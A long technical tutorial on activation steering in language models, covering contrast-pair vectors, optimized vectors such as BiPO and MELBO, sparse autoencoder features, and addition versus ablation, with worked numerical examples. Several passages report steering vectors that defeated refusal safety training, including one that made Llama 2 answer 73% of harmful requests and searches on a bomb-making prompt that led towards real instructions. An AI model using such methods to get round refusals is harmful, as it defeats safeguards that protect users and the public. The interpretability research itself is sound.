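Experiments on real models mostly support this. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that logistic regression and a similar linear classifier were the most accurate at telling true statements from false ones, while the difference in means did reasonably well. When Zou and colleagues compared directions for how pleasant a situation is, the logistic probe was the most accurate, but adding or subtracting its direction hardly changed the model's output. The difference in means did best across their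 reading and control tests combined. The ITI scores of 34.8 and 42.3 also fit this pattern.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain how this can happen with truth. If another feature varies among the statements and its direction isn't at right angles to the truth direction, a logistic probe's direction tilts away from the truth direction, which reduces the variation from the other feature. The difference in means doesn't tilt if the other feature is equally common in true and false statements. In their experiments, the difference in means was about as accurate as logistic regression and had more causal influence on the models' outputs. When classifying data that resemble the training data, they also use a version that corrects for the variances, as we did to get from (2, 1) to (0.5, 1).

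*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) gives a theoretical argument for the difference in means. If each positive activation equals its negative partner plus the same constant vector, the average difference recovers that vector exactly. A classifier finds roughly the right direction but the wrong length, and PCA may find something else. The argument depends heavily on the vector being constant, but the contrast vectors of Zou and colleagues worked better than a fixed vector because they changed with the input. The criticism of PCA also applies only if all the differences point the same way. If half of them were reversed, PCA would recover the constant vector's direction too.

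### Confounds

Adding examples averages out noise but doesn't remove a confound, which is something other than the concept that differs systematically between the positive and negative texts. A gender imbalance, for example, made White's smile vector change more than the smile. Suppose the positive texts in our example are also longer, and their length moves their activations by a further (0, 1). The difference in means is then (2, 2), and collecting another thousand texts of the same kind won't correct it. Probes are also vulnerable, because they use anything that helps predict the label.

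The answer letters in CAA are an obvious possible confound. If "A" shows the behaviour in 60% of the questions and "B" in 40%, the average contains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 times the difference between the letters. If the split is even, this part cancels. Panickssery and colleagues plotted the activations in two dimensions and found that they could always separate them by letter. They then checked whether the activations also separated by behaviour, which they expect only if the dataset captures the behaviour. This check is useful for the letters but can't rule out a confound that always accompanies the behaviour.

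Some confounds come from the concept's usual associations. Zou and colleagues built a detector for immorality that responded when a model wrote about threatening children with a gun, as intended, but also to the words "use the gun" in harmless text. When LAT is run on very small samples, the first principal component can pick up a superficial feature of the texts instead of the concept. Zou and colleagues attribute the much lower accuracy of a few of their runs to this.

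### How many examples

In the worked example, the difference from a single unmatched pair has a typical error of √8 ≈ 2.8 on the first axis and √2 ≈ 1.4 on the second, which is larger than the true difference of (2, 1). Averaging over 100 pairs divides both errors by 10. Matching the pairs more closely reduces the noise before any averaging, which is how ActAdd can succeed with one pair.

The number of examples used varies widely. Zou and colleagues recommend between 5 and 128 pairs for LAT, and Li and colleagues report that as few as 40 examples can be enough for ITI. Panickssery and colleagues used between 290 and 1,000 pairs for each behaviour, and *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) sets a maximum of 1,000 per task.

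Braun measured how quickly the vector stabilizes as the number of pairs grows, by comparing vectors from smaller samples with one from 500 pairs. For most of 36 datasets, their cosine similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. A few hundred pairs therefore seem to be enough for a stable difference in means, although a stable vector can still point in a confounded direction.

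More examples may also allow stronger steering. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that vectors from small datasets worked best at low strengths, while those from larger datasets kept improving as the strength increased, until text quality collapsed. The raw difference between positive and negative activations shrank as the datasets grew, which we should expect because noise adds length. In our example, the average squared length falls from 15 with one unmatched pair, of which 10 is noise, to 5.1 with 100 pairs.

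*What Can We Actually Steer?* concludes from such results that the separation between positive and negative examples poorly predicts whether steering will succeed. Braun found the opposite. Vectors were more reliable for datasets whose two classes separated well, whether the activations were projected on the difference in means, a linear discriminant or a logistic probe. The two may disagree partly because they measure separation differently, since classes can overlap even when the difference vector between them is long.

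### Which token and which layer

Most methods record the activation at the last token of the text, or at one near the end. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is that attention allows this activation to contain information from all the tokens before it.

That can be a disadvantage if the earlier text is misleading. Zou and colleagues tested this by adding a user's wrong opinion to questions about which of two situations was happier. With LLaMA-2-Chat 13B, the accuracy of readings from the last token fell from 80.4% to 71.7%. Readings from the word "happiness" in the template started slightly lower, at 78.6%, but fell only to 76.9%. On a set of school science questions with the 70-billion-parameter model, however, readings from the last part of the word "truthfulness" lost more accuracy than readings from the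 last token.

The layer where a vector is recorded matters because a model needs several layers to work out what a text means. Turner and colleagues recorded the difference between "Anger" and "Calm" at several depths of GPT-2-XL and added each one at layer 20. The difference between the initial token vectors had almost no effect. The difference recorded just before layer 2 made some completions noticeably angrier, and the one recorded at layer 20 had the strongest effect. In Llama 2, Panickssery and colleagues found that activations began to separate by behaviour about a third of the way through the model, sometimes suddenly. For refusal in the 7-billion-parameter version, the separation appeared at layer 10.

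Researchers usually choose the layer by trying all of them. In tests of CAA, the best layer was 13 or a neighbouring layer in the 7-billion-parameter model, and usually 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. The best layer also depends on the concept. In GPT-2-XL, the "Love" vector worked best at layer 6, but a vector for conspiracy theories worked better at layer 23.

A vector can work at layers other than the one it came from. The CAA vectors from layer 13 worked even better at some earlier layers, but their effect dropped steeply at around layer 17. Panickssery and colleagues suggest that the model may already have used the relevant information by that layer.

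These comparisons have two weaknesses. Panickssery and colleagues used the same multiplier at every layer, although the best strength may differ between layers. They also chose the best layer using the same 50 test questions per behaviour that they used to report the results, so the effects may look slightly larger than they would on new questions. Zou and colleagues avoided the second problem for several concepts by choosing LAT's layer with 25 separate examples.

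## Vectors found by optimization

Researchers can find a direction with contrast pairs or probes, then test whether adding it changes the model's text. They can also start with the desired text and search for a vector that makes the model produce it.

### Training the vector and nothing else

The search works like ordinary training, except that the model's weights stay frozen and only the vector's entries change.

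1. Choose a layer and insert a vector v there, made of zeros or small random numbers.
2. Run the model on a prompt x followed by a response y that shows the desired behaviour, adding v to the activations at that layer.
3. Calculate the loss, a number that falls as the model gives the response a higher probability.
4. Work backwards through the later layers to find how the loss would change with each entry of v. These rates of change are the gradient.
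5. Move v a small step against the gradient, and repeat with other examples.

The usual loss is

L(v) = − the sum over all examples and all response tokens of log p(yₜ | x, earlier tokens of y, h ← h + v)

where p is the probability that the model, with v added, gives to the response's next token. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, call this the language modelling objective. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) uses it in its plainest form, with a vector that starts at zero.

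We can follow the search by hand in two dimensions. Suppose the later layers turn an activation h into a probability σ(u · h − 4) of a formal response, with u = (1, 0). For x = (3, 1) the probability is σ(−1) = 0.27. The gradient of the loss is −(1 − p)u, so with a step size of 1 the vector v becomes (0.73, 0) after one update and (1.30, 0) after two, and the probability rises to 0.43 and then 0.57. The vector grows along u because the probability depends on h only through u · h. The calculation does not use the formality direction d = (0.6, 0.8), and a vector of the same length along d would raise the probability only to 0.44. The later layers of a real model are more complicated, so the direction of the gradient differs between prompts and changes as v grows.

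### One vector for each sentence

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, used this kind of search to find their one-sentence vectors. They gave the 12-layer GPT-2 model only the vector and a beginning-of-sentence token. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with the target and is 100 for a perfect copy. Vectors added at every position in layer 6 or 7 scored 100, compared with 34 for vectors added to the initial token vectors and 7 for those added just before the output.

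These vectors don't transfer between inputs because they aren't optimized to. The objective includes one sentence and no user's prompt, so the vector does little more than store that sentence. Its 768 numbers take up 1,536 bytes, while a 128-token sentence takes up about 896 as plain text. Recovering the sentence does draw on the model's knowledge of English, however. Recovery was worse when Subramani and colleagues shuffled the words of their sentences, and worse still when they used random tokens.

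They also used averaging to make a more general vector. They found vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant reviews, subtracted one average from the other, and added multiples of the difference to the vector for a new review. At a multiple of 1.0, "the desserts were very bland" was unchanged, and at 1.5 the output described the desserts as "very tasty". This is a difference in means calculated from optimized vectors instead of activations. They still had to search for each new review's own vector before they could change the review.

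The more practical solution is to train one vector on many prompts at once, so that it can lower the loss only by helping across the whole set. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports training a single vector of 2,048 numbers on 48,000 examples of a numerical prediction task. The vector's average error was 3.57 on the validation examples and 3.54 on the test set, so it had not simply memorized its training data. It failed on inputs altered to differ from the training data, while a model whose weights were trained still made useful predictions.

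### Training on desired and undesired answers

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, trained vectors on pairs of answers, with a method called bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO). They used pairs because a vector trained only to make good responses more likely isn't trained against bad ones.

Cao and colleagues started from a weakness in Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), which takes its vector from the activation at an answer letter. Panickssery and colleagues had found that the model usually justified the letter it was given. Cao and colleagues found that it often didn't, especially when the option was unethical. When it doesn't, the activation at the letter is a poor guide to what the model will write. For example, one CAA question asks whether to claim some buried gold in secret. Cao and colleagues appended "(A)", the answer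 in favour, and added the CAA vector for wealth-seeking, but Llama 2 7B Chat still advised against it.

BiPO drops the letters and uses complete responses. Each example has a question q, a response T that shows the target behaviour, and a response O that shows the opposite. The loss is

L(v) = −log σ( sβ × [ log( p(T | q, sv) / p(T | q) ) − log( p(O | q, sv) / p(O | q) ) ] )

Here p(T | q) is the original model's probability of the response T, and p(T | q, sv) is its probability with sv added. The sign s is randomly set to +1 or −1 in each update, and β, usually 0.1, controls how far the steered model may move from the original. The vector v starts at zero, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. If adding v doubles the probability of T and halves that of O, the bracket becomes log 4 = 1.386 and, with β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.626. When s is −1, the training subtracts v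 and rewards lowering the probability of T relative to O, which is meant to make −v a good vector for the opposite behaviour.

BiPO's largest advantage was on refusals. Llama 2 7B Chat answered none of a set of harmful requests, either without steering or with vectors from two contrast-pair methods. With the BiPO vector it answered 73%, as judged by GPT-4. Subtracting the vector blocked attacks that add an optimized string to the request, reducing their success rate from 16% to 0%. Another BiPO vector made the model agree that NATO is a multinational rock band. The four vectors that the researchers checked barely changed scores on a general knowledge test.

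These gains may depend on the model. In 2025, Turner and Kurzeja reported that BiPO vectors had raised the TruthfulQA scores of two Gemini 1.5 models by more than 10%. The next version of Gemini responded much better to prompting, the vectors no longer outperformed prompting, and the team ended the project. They also found that training in one direction worked about as well as training in both, so the random sign may matter less than the paired answers.

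Wu and colleagues attribute some of BiPO's limits to the ratios in its loss. The ratios compare the steered model with the original and discourage large departures from it, but steering is often meant to produce text that the original model would almost never write, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming. Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), their alternative, leaves out the ratios and gives the steered response extra weight if the original model is unlikely to produce it. To steer in the opposite direction, RePS removes any positive projection on the vector instead of subtracting the vector, and trains the model to prefer the ordinary response in that state. Removing the projection would take our x from (3, 1) to the remainder (1.44, −1.08). RePS also varies the steering strength at random during training, and it needed only 72 pairs of responses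 for each concept.

*Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs* (2026) uses preference training to learn one direction from the dialogues of several human tutors, along with a separate positive strength for each tutor. This takes fewer parameters than learning a direction for each tutor, but it can only represent differences of degree along that shared direction, not tutors who differ in kind.

### One direction for detection and steering

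None of these losses requires the vector to be useful for reading a concept from the model's activations. Rank-one representation finetuning (ReFT-r1), introduced earlier in 2025, trains one vector w for both reading and steering.

At each token, the detection score is the activation's dot product with w, or zero if the product is negative. During training, the method averages the k highest scores in the text, multiplies w by this average, and adds the result to every activation. The loss combines the language modelling loss on responses that contain the concept, calculated with this addition in place, and a penalty on all scores outside the top k. The penalty pushes w towards a direction that responds to only a few tokens.

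Suppose x and y are activations at two positions in the same text, k is 2, and w currently equals d. The scores are 2.6 and 4.6, their average is 3.6, and the method adds 3.6 × d = (2.16, 2.88) to both activations. If this doesn't make the response more probable, the gradient changes w, and the detection scores change with it. After training, a researcher can use the scores to find the concept in new text, or add w at a chosen strength to promote it. The best direction for reading is often not the best for steering, so w is probably a compromise.

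### Searching without a target

An optimizer doesn't need a desired response at all. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for vectors that change the model's later activations as much as possible, and then read the output to see what each vector did. With one of their recommended settings, the objective is

maximize, over all v of length R, the sum over prompts and token positions of ‖z(v) − z(0)‖²

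where z(v) is the activation at a later layer with v added at an earlier one, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. By default, they add v at layer 8 and measure the change eight layers before the end. They train the vectors one at a time, and can keep each new vector at right angles to the earlier ones so that the search doesn't return the same vector twice.

The length R has to be fixed, since otherwise the optimizer could just make v longer. If R is too small, the output barely changes, and if it is too large, the model produces gibberish. For most of the prompts tested, a range of values in between produced fluent text that differed from the normal answer. Random vectors of the same length usually left the answer unchanged or only reworded it, which suggests that the search finds unusually influential directions.

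These directions have unpredictable effects. Mack and Turner trained 32 vectors on Qwen-14B-Chat with one prompt, a request for bomb-making instructions, and most only changed the wording of the model's refusal. Of the four they singled out, two made the model answer as if the question were about Dungeons & Dragons or Minecraft, and two led towards real instructions. Subtracting one of the latter two made the model refuse harmless requests, such as a request to explain how to tie one's shoes. In a smaller Qwen model, a vector trained on a single arithmetic problem made the model work through problems step by step and raised its accuracy on other problems of the same type from 11% to 63%.

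Later searches have optimized something more complicated than a single vector and then extracted vectors from it. *Deep causal transcoding*, a follow-up to the same project, trains a small network to imitate how ten or more layers transform a change in the residual stream, and uses that network's input directions as steering vectors. *Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* trained 20 sets of low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to the weights, to make a Qwen model behave differently. For five of the sets, the average difference in activations gave a single vector with an interpretable effect similar to that of the adapters.

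### A vector that works may not be the model's own

An optimized vector is known to change the model's output, which a probe's direction hasn't been shown to do. But optimization requires only that change, so it can find a vector that the model would never produce from ordinary text. A commenter on Mack and Turner's post objected that such vectors may show how a network can be made to work instead of how it does work. A partial answer in the discussion is that their search doesn't target any particular behaviour, so it is less likely to force one on the model, and that it found hidden behaviours the researchers had deliberately trained into a model.

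Goldman-Wetzler and Turner (2024), in *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, give the clearest evidence that a vector can cause a behavior without matching how the model represents it. They started with a vector that made a model write code and found more than 800 others with very similar effects, all at right angles to it and to each other. If the model represents "write code" as one direction, at most one of these vectors can match it.

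Geometry may explain part of this. In our example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, yet both raise the projection on u by 1. The same could be true of 800 vectors at right angles to each other, but then on average no more than 1/800 of each one's squared length could lie along any single direction. It seems more likely that the later layers can produce the same behaviour in several ways. Either way, any of these vectors can be used to make a model write code, but we learn little from having one of them about how the model represents code.

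### "Without optimization"

Turner and colleagues stressed that activation addition (ActAdd), which only subtracts one prompt's activations from another's, "does not require any machine optimization". Training a vector still takes more computation. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) used BiPO to make Llama 3.1 70B more or less relationship-seeking, trying nine layers and three training lengths on a machine with eight high-end GPUs. *COLD-Steer* (2026) also notes that training needs many labelled examples, several passes through them, and a good deal of tuning.

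However, this claim is about one method and isn't a definition of activation engineering. Turner and colleagues counted the gradient searches of Subramani and colleagues as activation engineering. They also used a search guided by the output to choose ActAdd's layer and coefficient, trying different values and looking at the results, though they searched over two numbers instead of 1,600. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) includes trained vectors as a category of steering vectors, which it calls "fine-tuned", alongside optimization-free vectors and vectors from sparse autoencoders.

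### Where a trained vector becomes finetuning

The boundary between steering and finetuning is thin, so the term "fine-tuned steering vector" makes sense even though steering is meant to be an alternative to finetuning. Parameter-efficient finetuning trains a small number of parameters and freezes the rest. One such method, BitFit, trains only the biases, which are constants that a layer adds to its output whatever the input. A steering vector added at every position is also such a constant. Wu and colleagues note the similarity and say the main difference is where the constant is added. BitFit usually changes a bias inside a component, before the component's output joins the residual stream, whereas a steering vector is usually added to the stream afterwards.

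*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) has both names in its title. In its experiments, a model attempts each problem several times and earns a reward for each correct final answer. The experiments apply this reinforcement learning to all the weights, to low-rank adapters alone, or to steering vectors alone. All three cases are training in the same sense.

The trained methods differ more usefully in how much the change depends on the input:

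| What is trained | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Steering vector | The same vector every time |
| ReFT-r1, during training | One vector, by an amount that depends on the text |
| Higher-rank representation finetuning | Several vectors, by amounts that depend on the activation |
| Rank-one low-rank adapter | One vector, by an amount that depends on the layer's input |

*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) describes the last row as a steering vector with an input-dependent weight. The paper fits constant vectors, totaling 288,768 numbers for one image generator, to reproduce the effect of the weight changes made by reinforcement learning.

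Wu and colleagues train steering vectors, representation finetuning and low-rank adapters with the same objective, and call all three intervention-based steering. The older definition of activation engineering requires a frozen model. Steering vectors and representation finetuning meet that definition however much training they need. A low-rank adapter meets it only until someone merges the adapter into the weights, although merging doesn't change the model's output.

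## Features learned by sparse autoencoders

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on activations from ordinary text, and only afterwards look for concepts among its directions.

### Why the dictionary is larger than the activation space

The residual stream of GPT-2-XL has 1,600 dimensions, so at most 1,600 directions can all be at right angles to each other. The superposition hypothesis requires only that directions be nearly at right angles, and the number of such directions that can fit in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions.

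Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the networks stored only the two most important, in directions at right angles. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the networks stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

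The pentagon also shows how features in superposition interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in it are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.31, while the other pairs have a dot product of −0.81. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the activation's dot products with the five directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, and a threshold of 0.5 picks out the right feature. But if the first and third features are both active, the dot products are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5 and −0.5, and the second feature has the largest even though it is inactive. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once. Features interfere less in 1,600 dimensions, but Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their results applied to real networks.

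If the hypothesis is right, a complete list of a model's directions must have more entries than the activation has numbers. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons. Recovering 131,072 unknown feature strengths from 512 numbers is possible only if nearly all the strengths are zero.

Bricken and colleagues first tried to train language models without superposition, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things. They explain this with an example of four equally common features, each of which predicts a different next token. The average loss is about 0.8 if a neuron is active for only one feature and about 0.7 if it is active for two, so training favours a neuron that responds to two. The researchers chose sparse autoencoders over more powerful algorithms partly because those algorithms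 might find features that the model itself can't extract from its activations.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two layers. For an activation a, they compute

fᵢ(a) = max(0, eᵢ · a + bᵢ)

â = c + the sum over all features of fᵢ(a) × dᵢ

The first line, the encoder, computes the value of each feature i. It takes the dot product of the activation with a list of weights eᵢ, adds a constant bᵢ, and replaces any negative result with zero. The second line, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction dᵢ by the feature's value and adds the products to a constant vector c. The sum, â, approximates the activation.

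Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce the average of

L = ‖a − â‖² + λ × the sum over all features of fᵢ(a) × ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second penalizes active features, which keeps most features at zero, and λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Templeton and colleagues include the length ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the feature values and lengthening the directions, without changing the copy. Neither term involves concepts or the model's output, so researchers can use a feature's effect on the output as an independent test of what it means.

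In the worked example, let the formality direction d = (0.6, 0.8) be one feature's decoder direction, and let its encoder be

f(a) = max(0, 0.5a₁ + a₂ − 1.5)

For x = (3, 1) and y = (1, 5), this gives

f(x) = 1.5 + 1 − 1.5 = 1.0

f(y) = 0.5 + 5 − 1.5 = 4.0

The projections on d were 2.6 and 4.6. One reason for the difference is that a projection also picks up other features whose directions overlap with d. Suppose that c is zero and that a second feature, with direction (1, 0), has a value of 2.4 on x. The copy of x is then

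1.0 × (0.6, 0.8) + 2.4 × (1, 0) = (3.0, 0.8)

which is close to (3, 1). The squared error is 0.04 and the penalty is 3.4λ. The second feature contributes 2.4 × 0.6 = 1.44 to the projection of 2.6, although it has nothing to do with formality. If it were the only feature present, the activation would be (2.4, 0). The projection on d would still be 1.44, but the formality feature would be zero, because 1.2 − 1.5 is negative.

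### Three things called "the feature"

Authors use "feature" for three parts of this calculation.

| Meaning | In the example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Activation value | 1.0 for x, 4.0 for y | Measures how active the feature is on one input |
| Encoder weights | (0.5, 1), with the constant −1.5 | Detect the feature |
| Decoder direction | (0.6, 0.8) | Writes the feature into the copy of the activation |

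*LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) uses "feature" to mean the decoder direction. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) defines a feature as the encoder weights and the decoder direction together, because a feature may be easy to interpret from one but not the other.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) and some other early work used the same weights for the encoder and decoder, so each feature had the same direction in both. Neel Nanda argued against sharing weights in a comment published with the paper by Bricken and colleagues. He reasoned that the decoder has to match the feature's true direction as closely as possible, while the encoder has to distinguish the feature from similar ones, so it should shift away from their directions. In an SAE that Nanda had trained, the median cosine similarity between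 a feature's encoder weights and its decoder direction was only 0.5.

Later measurements of the cosine between a feature's encoder and decoder vary. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a mean of 0.57, with higher values for features that overlap little with others, as we would expect from Nanda's argument. Liu and Deng found a mean of about 0.8 in most layers of Gemma-2-9B, about 0.55 in its early layers, and much lower values in Llama-3.1-8B than in Gemma. The cosine in our example is 0.98, so the encoder and decoder of a real feature usually differ far more than ours do.

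Liu and Deng also compared each feature's encoder weights with the model's input tokens, to see which tokens would activate the feature, and its decoder direction with the output tokens, to see which ones it would promote. In the first layers of Llama-3.1-8B, many features had encoder weights that matched a coherent group of tokens, but almost none had a decoder direction that did. By the last layer, over half of the decoder directions matched such a group, but almost none of the encoder weights did. What activates a feature can therefore be a poor guide to its effect on the output, which is one reason some features detect a concept but don't steer the model towards it.

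A good decoder direction isn't enough either. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes features that have the correct decoder directions but whose encoders almost never activate them, usually because another feature gets a higher score first. Comparing decoder directions can't reveal this problem. For finding duplicate features, however, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) recommends comparing decoder directions, since two encoders can be similar just because both must keep their features inactive most of the time.

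### Finding and labelling a feature

The best-known example is Anthropic's 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. In each SAE, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. The SAEs' reconstructions of the activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance, and the rest was error that the features did not capture.

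Many of the features were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million usable features.

A newly learned feature has an index number but no label. To label it, researchers collect the texts that activate it most and look for what they have in common, or ask a language model to do so. They then test the label on other texts. For example, one feature was active on the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in a Python program and on similar mistakes in two other programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence, so it wasn't a general typo detector. It also responded to division by zero and other faults, so Templeton and colleagues concluded that it represents errors in code.

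To check some labels more systematically, they had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 activating examples fitted the label for each of several features. The examples with the strongest activations almost always fitted, and those with weaker activations fitted less well. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. These ratings measure how often the concept is present when the feature is active. It was harder to measure how often the feature is active when the concept is present, because that requires an unbiased collection of texts about the concept.

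To find features for a particular concept, researchers can run the model on a suitable prompt and look at the most active features. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five were features for the bridge itself, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the names of particular bridges, and famous landmarks. The most active features often concern punctuation or wording, so Templeton and colleagues also used sets of prompts and kept the features that were active on all the positive examples and inactive on the negative ones.

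The SAE learns its directions without labels, but people still use examples of a concept to choose among them, which is close to the use of contrast pairs. To find features for a language, Wong and colleagues took 100 sentences in that language, kept the features active on every sentence, and discarded those also active on every sequence of random tokens. This removed almost all the candidates, typically leaving fewer than five features per language.

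### Costly once, cheap per concept, and incomplete

Training an SAE takes much more data and compute than making a single steering vector. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations for a one-layer model, while a few hundred pairs are usually enough for a stable difference in means. But the SAE needs training only once, and finding a feature in it may then take only one or two prompts. Many researchers skip the training and use published SAEs, as Wong and colleagues did for every layer of two Gemma 3 models and Llama 3.1 8B.

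An SAE can also reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. Templeton and colleagues cite the Othello-playing model, where the choice between "black" and "current player" greatly affected the classifiers. An SAE doesn't require anyone to make that choice in advance.

However, Wehner and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder may not have a feature for the concept an engineer needs, such as honesty. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. The researchers estimated that capturing a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion live features, and that finding every feature in every layer would take much more computation than training the model did.

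A missing feature doesn't mean that the model lacks the concept, or even that the SAE's reconstruction of the model's activations has lost it. For example, an SAE with no feature for New York City could still represent the city by combining features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state". Common concepts can be hard to isolate too. Wong and colleagues found that the main features for Portuguese, German, Polish and Chinese were strongly active on those languages, but the one for English was barely active on English. Wong and colleagues suggest that these models mix English with general concepts.

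The size of the dictionary also affects how narrow each feature is. The smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven more specific ones. The directions available for steering towards San Francisco therefore depend on the dictionary. With contrast pairs, researchers set the breadth of the concept through the examples they choose.

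### Newer designs and the position in 2026

The penalty in the original loss also makes the values of active features too low, a problem called shrinkage. If the copy is perfect, lowering a value slightly adds almost no squared error but reduces the penalty in proportion, so training favors lower values. Several later designs instead change how the encoder keeps features at zero. TopK SAEs keep only the K highest values for each activation. JumpReLU SAEs set a value to zero if it is below a learned threshold and otherwise leave it unchanged. With a threshold of 1.5 in place of the constant −1.5, our feature would have a value of 2.5 on x and 5.5 on y.

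Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, changed how the encoder computes a feature's score. A dot product grows with the length of the activation, so doubling x to (6, 2) raises our original feature from 1.0 to 3.5 even though the activation points the same way. They found that ordinary SAEs waste features on detecting length, even though the model's rescaling step removes length before the next part of a layer receives the activation. Their encoder uses a learned mixture of cosine and length. When both kinds of SAE copied activations equally accurately, the new encoder's features matched recognizable concepts far more often, though not for every task or at every depth.

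SAEs are still widely used in 2026, but there is no agreed way to tell whether a dictionary is good. Templeton and colleagues already warned that accuracy and sparsity are only stand-ins for interpretability. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports that dictionaries contain redundant features, as well as features with several meanings, which SAEs were meant to eliminate. Researchers are also revising the assumption that each feature corresponds to one direction. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some meaningful features have a more complicated shape, such as the circle formed by the days of the week, but that sparse methods can still help find them.

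## Adding a vector, ablating a direction, and building either into the weights

Once researchers have a direction, from whatever source, they usually either add a multiple of it to the model's activations or remove it from them. They can do either while the model runs, or edit the weights to produce the same effect.

### Addition

Addition moves every activation by the same amount:

h ← h + αd

The coefficient α sets the strength. With α = 4 and d = (0.6, 0.8), the added vector is (2.4, 3.2), so our two activations become

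x + 4d = (3, 1) + (2.4, 3.2) = (5.4, 4.2)

y + 4d = (1, 5) + (2.4, 3.2) = (3.4, 8.2)

The projections of x and y on d rise from 2.6 and 4.6 to 6.6 and 8.6. The later layers now process both texts as more formal, but y is still 2 units more formal than x.

Adding a vector requires a coefficient, α, because a direction doesn't specify how far to move the activations. Researchers usually find α by trial and error. Turner and colleagues report that theirs is typically below 15, though it multiplies a raw difference between activations, not a vector of length 1.

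In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how the coefficient changes the probabilities a model gives to matched pairs of answers, one showing a concept and the other its opposite. They called the log of the ratio between the two probabilities "preference", and calculated "utility" from their sum, which falls when the model becomes more likely to write something else. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, preference rose roughly in a straight line as the coefficient grew, then levelled off. Utility was highest near a coefficient of zero and declined in both directions. Xu and colleagues suggest that a large addition pushes activations out of the region the later layers learned to handle.

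Some methods restore each activation's original length after the addition to limit the damage. Adding 4d lengthens x from 3.16 to 6.84. Shrinking the result back to 3.16 gives about (2.50, 1.94), which has a projection of only 3.05, so the same coefficient has a much weaker effect with this step than without it. The rescaling also cuts the remainder, the part of x unrelated to formality, to less than half its size.

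### Ablation

Ablation removes an activation's component along the direction:

h ← h − (h · d)d

For x, we subtract 2.6d = (1.56, 2.08), which leaves (1.44, −1.08). For y, we subtract 4.6d = (2.76, 3.68), which leaves (−1.76, 1.32). These are the two remainders we calculated at the start. Both have a projection of 0 on d, so the projection no longer distinguishes the more formal text from the other.

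Ablation doesn't need a coefficient, because each activation's own projection determines how much to remove. The vector's length doesn't affect the result if the formula divides by the squared length. With v = (3, 4), which is five times as long as d, the amount to subtract from x is (x · v / ‖v‖²)v = 13/25 × (3, 4) = (1.56, 2.08), the same as before. Ablating d a second time changes nothing, because the projection is already 0, whereas adding 4d a second time would raise the projections to 10.6 and 12.6.

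Subtracting a vector preserves the differences between activations along its direction, whereas ablation removes them. If we subtract 4d, x's projection falls past zero to −1.4 and y's falls to 0.6, so they still differ by 2. Subtraction pushes the text towards informality, while ablation stops the model from using this direction to represent how formal the text is.

Researchers can also subtract a(h · d)d to remove only a fraction a of the component, or add a(h · d)d to amplify it. Amplification widens the gap between x and y, but it can't introduce a concept into an activation whose projection onto d is zero.

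| Operation | x becomes | y becomes | Projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | (1, 5) | 2.6 and 4.6 |
| Add 4d | (5.4, 4.2) | (3.4, 8.2) | 6.6 and 8.6 |
| Subtract 4d | (0.6, −2.2) | (−1.4, 1.8) | −1.4 and 0.6 |
| Ablate d | (1.44, −1.08) | (−1.76, 1.32) | 0 and 0 |
| Ablate half of d | (2.22, −0.04) | (−0.38, 3.16) | 1.3 and 2.3 |
| Amplify d, with a = 1 | (4.56, 3.08) | (3.76, 8.68) | 5.2 and 9.2 |

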